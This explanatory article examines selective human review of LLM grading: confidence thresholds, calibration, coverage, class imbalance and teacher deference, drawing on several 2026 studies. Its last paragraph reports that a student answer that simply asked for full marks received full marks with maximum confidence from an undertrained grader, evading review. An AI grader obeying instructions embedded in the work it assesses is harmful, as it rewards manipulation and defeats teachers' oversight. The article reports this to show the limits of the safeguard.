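Even a good LLM grader puts some students on the wrong side of a grade boundary. A school can reduce the damage by having teachers mark the answers the LLM is most likely to get wrong and accepting the LLM's marks on the rest. This is called selective review, and it takes five steps:

1. The LLM scores every answer.
2. Software gives each score a confidence value, usually between 0 and 1.
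3. The teacher marks a sample of answers and uses it to choose a threshold.
4. The software accepts scores at or above the threshold and refers the other answers to the teacher.
5. The teacher checks a random sample of the accepted scores.

Coverage is the share of answers whose LLM scores the software accepts. The error rate is the share of accepted scores that differ from the reference score. A higher threshold usually lowers both.

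Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiLLER*, tried the first four steps on an exam from a master's course in data mining. Their grader is a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and its confidence is how strongly it favours the chosen mark over the other permitted marks. They tested it on 180 answers and counted a difference of two or more marks as a large error. The last column is a new calculation that assumes the teacher marks every referred answer correctly.

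| Threshold | Answers referred | Accepted scores that match the teacher's | Large errors left | Correct marks after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 74% | 12 | 74% |
| 0.45 | 19 | 79% | 4 | 81% |
| 0.50 | 29 | 82% | 3 | 85% |
| 0.60 | 53 | 87% | 1 | 91% |

With the threshold at 0.50, which the team fixed before the test, the teacher marks 29 answers and catches 9 of the 12 large errors. Marking 29 answers at random would catch about two, so the confidence values help to find large errors.

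In the paper's main result, only 16% of answers go to the teacher, but this figure leaves out the answers the teacher had already marked. Of the exam's 976 answers, the team used 657 for fine-tuning and 139 for calibration. A teacher would mark those 796 and about 16% of the remaining 180, or 825 in total. That saves 151 answers, or 15%. The saving grows with the size of the course. If the same 796 marked answers were enough for an exam with 5,000 answers, the teacher would mark about 29% of the 5,000. The team calls the first batch small but didn't test whether fewer answers would be enough.

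### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the scores with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), where 0 is perfect. Researchers sort the scores into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

Selective review needs good calibration, but it also needs the grader's confidence to be higher on right scores than on wrong ones. A grader that is right 75% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.75 on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a teacher can't use its confidence to choose which answers to check.

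Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared three measures of a model's confidence across seven open-weight models and three collections of science answers. The models judged whether an answer met one rubric item, yes or no. The first measure was the confidence the model stated when asked, from 1 to 10. The second was the share of five runs that agreed with the majority. The third was the probability the model assigned to the word "yes" or "no".

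Stated confidence had the lowest ECE, at 0.166, against 0.229 for repeated voting and 0.235 for word probability. It also takes less compute than voting, which needs five runs. But 86% of the stated and word-probability values were above 0.8, although the models were right only about 70% to 78% of the time. Voting scores were even more concentrated, with all five runs agreeing on 89.5% of answers. A teacher who chose 0.8 as a reasonable threshold would accept nearly all the grades.

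Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, found the opposite order. In their test of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, repeated voting was better calibrated than stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.029 against 0.051. They first adjusted every method's values using marked answers, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used raw values, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A school's choice of method seems to matter less than whether it adjusts the values using its own marked work.

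CHiLLER used a common correction called temperature scaling. The software divides the model's log-probabilities by a number T before converting them into confidence values. If only marks of 2 and 3 are possible, and the log-probability of a 2 is two units higher, the model's confidence in the 2 is e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88. With T = 2, the gap shrinks to one unit and the confidence falls to 0.73, but the mark stays the same.

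The right T can change from year to year. Raikote and colleagues found that a value fitted to earlier editions of the data mining course made the grader overconfident on the new exam.

### A teacher with 130 scripts

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues also calculated how many judgements a school could accept while keeping the error rate among them at 10%. The table gives the averages for the four large models with stated confidence and applies them to a teacher with 130 scripts and one yes/no judgement to make on each.

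| Collection | Accuracy without review | Coverage at 10% error | Accepted, out of 130 | Wrong among accepted | Left for the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciEntsBank (short science answers) | 78% | 31% | 40 | 4 | 90 |
| Beetle (short answers on electronics) | 74% | 17% | 22 | 2 | 108 |
| RiceChem (long chemistry answers) | 74% | 4% | 5 | 0 or 1 | 125 |

The real saving on the chemistry answers would be even smaller, because each answer is graded on several rubric items and teachers have to read it if the software refers even one item to them.

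The best-calibrated model in the study, GPT-OSS-120B, could cover only about 20% of SciEntsBank at this error rate, less than the four-model average of 31%. So a school should compare models by their coverage at the error rate it can accept, not by ECE. These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may cover more.

Teachers lose much of the saving because they have to mark scripts to set the threshold. Suppose a teacher wants to be 95% sure that no more than 10% of accepted scores are wrong. A grader with an error rate of exactly 10% would get 29 scores in a row right about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047), so the teacher needs at least 29 accepted scores with no errors. At 31% coverage, the teacher would have to mark about 94 scripts to get them. The teacher could then accept the LLM's scores for about 11 of the remaining 36 scripts.

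With ten questions per script, selective review appears to save more marking because the teacher can pool all 1,300 answers. Marking 94 of them would leave 1,206, and the software would accept about 374 of those. But with a pooled threshold, the teacher could miss a question on which the grader gives wrong marks with high confidence.

### Twenty scorings of every answer

Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, tested a system called SURE on a programming course for psychology students at the University of Amsterdam. The test covered 46 students and 130 questions in five assignments, with each answer scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Three small models scored every answer 20 times. SURE takes the most common score and uses that score's share of the runs as its confidence. An ensemble combines the runs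 of all three models.

The researchers chose a threshold of 0.7 based on the first assignment and applied it to the other four. They simulated the teacher by replacing each referred score with the score one of the human graders had already given. The table shows the ensemble's results on the Dutch 10-point grading scale. The human range runs from the lowest to the highest grade a student would get from the human marks.

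| Assignment | Grades inside the human range, no review | With review | Furthest outside the range, no review | With review | Marking time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 91% | 1.4 | 0.4 | 55–58% |
| 3 | 26% | 89% | 1.8 | 0.3 | 44–50% |
| 4 | 54% | 91% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 26–29% |
| 5 | 48% | 85% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 45–46% |

Without review, one student's grade on assignment 4 was 3.2 points outside the range the human graders would have given, and review removed errors of that size. Some of this improvement is built into the test, because the graders' own marks define the range and replacing LLM scores with those marks pulls grades into it. The graders would still spend between 42% and 74% of their usual time on marking.

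Grader 1 took 748 minutes to mark assignments 2 to 5 and would have needed about 403 with the ensemble. The grader also spent 186 minutes marking the first assignment, which was needed to set the threshold, so the saving over the whole course is about 37%. These times don't include running the models or checking the accepted scores.

A single model saved more time but made more mistakes, because it often gave the same wrong score in nearly every run. Running it more times can't fix this, but adding different models helped, since they didn't all make the same mistakes.

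The researchers then tried GPT-5, and an ensemble of GPT-5 with two weaker models. GPT-5 alone put 36 of the 46 course grades inside the human range without review and 40 with review, which still saved 93% of the marking time. The ensemble with review reached 44, but this meant 432 minutes of marking for grader 1 instead of 52. Korthals and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models may make human review unnecessary. This is plausible for low-stakes work, since GPT-5's unreviewed grades were at most 0.6 points outside the range, but one course with 46 students is thin evidence.

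Rewriting the rubric was an easier way to reduce errors. One item took off a point if the student didn't "explicitly" mention division by zero, and GPT-4o penalised students who wrote that you can't divide by 0. In the team's earlier study, GPT-4o misgraded 45% of answers to that question. With looser wording, the error rate across the new models was 14%. A teacher could make this kind of change after reading a few referred answers.

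### When eight models have to agree

In a post on when AI grading should hold back, Netresearch reports testing eight models on 1,056 answers to nine questions about Git, software that tracks changes to code. Accepting only high-confidence scores gave 94.0% agreement with the human marks at 80% coverage. A stricter rule, requiring all eight models to agree, raised agreement to 97.8% but lowered coverage to 61%.

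The eight-model rule accepted about 644 scores, of which 14 were wrong, and the looser rule accepted about 845, of which 51 were wrong. If the looser rule accepted mostly the same scores plus some others, nearly one in five of the extra scores was wrong, which seems too many for an exam.

In the same study, rewording the prompt changed the balance between wrong passes and wrong fails, so a school would have to repeat the check after every prompt change.

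Agreement between models is more useful for finding doubtful answers than for making scores more accurate. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok and GPT mark 180 submissions from a graduate software engineering course, and simple combinations of their scores came no closer to the human scores. In the SURE test, the ensemble's majority vote was also less accurate than GPT-5 alone. Models can also all agree on a wrong score, as the three systems often did on the British psychology essays.

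### Are the accepted answers all the same mark?

Class imbalance can make accepted scores look better than they are. In the invented exam used earlier to compare metrics, the teacher gave a 1 to 70 of the 100 scripts. Grader B gave a 1 to 53 scripts and was right on 45 of them (85%), but it was right on only 19 of the other 47. If its confidence is calibrated for each mark, it will be highest on the 1s, and a threshold of 0.8 will accept those 53 scripts and refer the rest to the teacher.

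Accuracy is 85% on the accepted scores, compared with 64% on all scripts. But the model gave every accepted script the same mark, so a grader that always gave that mark would also be 85% accurate on them, and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 0.

Grader B was still useful, because it found a group of scripts in which 85% deserved a 1, compared with 70% overall. In a fair comparison with the constant grader, which gives every script a 1, the teacher would also re-mark 47 of its scripts, chosen at random. About 84 of the 100 final marks would then be right (37 from the grader and 47 from the teacher), compared with 92 for grader B (45 and 47).

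In the study by Cong and colleagues, 2,645 of the 4,562 answers were incorrect, so calling every answer incorrect would be right 58% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B was right 70% of the time. When the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence were referred to teachers, it was right on about 90% of the rest. If teachers mark the referred answers correctly, 94% of all marks are right. A grader that calls every answer incorrect and refers 40% at random would reach 75%, so imbalance doesn't explain the large gain.

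The best results, though, came from a second program that combined all three of the model's confidence signals with the length of the answer and a measure of how much human marks varied among similar answers. The researchers trained it on 10% of the answers, about 456, with their human marks. By the published figures, GPT-OSS-20B was right on only about 41% of the answers referred to teachers, so reversing its verdicts on those answers would have been more accurate than keeping them. The second program was therefore partly acting as a better grader, and a school with 456 marked answers might do well to use them for grading directly.

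Neither the CHiLLER paper nor Netresearch's post gives the number of accepted answers at each mark, so readers can't make this comparison for either. Netresearch's 94% would be much less impressive if 90% of the answers about Git were correct.

A threshold also won't protect the best students if the grader confidently gives them a middling mark. The results should therefore include the error rate among accepted scores for each mark the teacher gave.

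### A QWK of 0.88 on 46 answers

Reporting QWK for the accepted answers avoids rewarding a constant grader, but it has other problems. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) describes the predecessor of CHiLLER. On 131 answers from the data mining course, the system accepted 35% of the scores. QWK was 0.882 on the accepted scores, which the paper calls expert-level, and 0.535 on the referred ones.

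The accepted group contains only 46 answers. Subtracting the paper's counts for referred answers from its counts for all answers shows that the grader matched the teacher's mark exactly on 21 of the 46, was one mark off on 20, and was further off on 5. An error of one mark is tolerable on questions worth 5, 8 or 10 marks, but fewer than half of these "expert-level" marks matched the teacher's. Mixing the three scales may also have raised QWK, as it can even for a grader that knows only how many marks a question is worth.

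The threshold still separated accurate scores from inaccurate ones. The average error was 0.70 marks on the accepted answers and 2.17 on the referred ones, and 69 of the 85 referred scores were wrong.

Results on the other two collections were less steady. On engineering answers scored on three levels, the system at first accepted over 90% of scores, with QWK between 0.59 and 0.69. When the team raised the threshold to 0.8, coverage fell to 45% and QWK rose to 0.84. On SciEntsBank, QWK among accepted scores went from 0.76 to 0.41 to 0.72 over three batches of new questions. A teacher marking the second batch would have had no warning that the accepted scores had become much worse, so the last of the five steps, checking a random sample, is necessary.

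### What teachers do with a referred answer

These results assume that a teacher marks referred answers as well as usual. Korthals and colleagues used scores from people who had never seen the LLM's mark, and Raikote and colleagues used existing grades. Cong and colleagues list studies with teachers as future work. The evidence so far doesn't show whether teachers correct wrong AI scores or leave them as they are.

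In the CHiLLER test, 19 of the 29 scores referred to the teacher were wrong. Without any review, 74% of the final marks are right. If the teacher corrects all 19 errors, this rises to 85%. If the teacher defers to the model on half of them, it rises only to about 80%, roughly halving the benefit of review.

CHiLLER's interface may encourage teachers to defer to the model, because it shows them the predicted mark, the words that influenced it and draft feedback, and lets them confirm the mark. Sapkota and Murshed want the instructor to remain responsible for the final grade, but a teacher who confirms every suggestion is only formally responsible. The software could hide the LLM's mark until the teacher has entered one, which would add little time because the teacher has to read the answer anyway.

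Hiding the LLM's mark for a random half of the referred answers would also measure the effect. If teachers agree with the LLM much more often when they can see its mark, they are either deferring to it or noticing something they would otherwise have missed. Including some answers whose marks senior examiners have already agreed, as English exam boards do to check human markers, would separate the two explanations. Researchers could also time the teachers in the same trial, since the times in the SURE study come from ordinary marking. Reviewing a suggested mark could be quicker, or slower if the teacher also checks the LLM's reasons.

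Checking a random sample of accepted scores misses most individual mistakes, as with the faulty essays in Massachusetts. In the CHiLLER test, three of the 151 accepted scores had large errors, and a random check of 15 would have a 27% chance of including any of them. A random check would probably also miss a student who has learned to manipulate the grader. When the CHiLLER team tried an answer that just asked for full marks, a version of the grader with too little training on the course gave it full marks with maximum confidence, so no confidence threshold would have sent it to a teacher.
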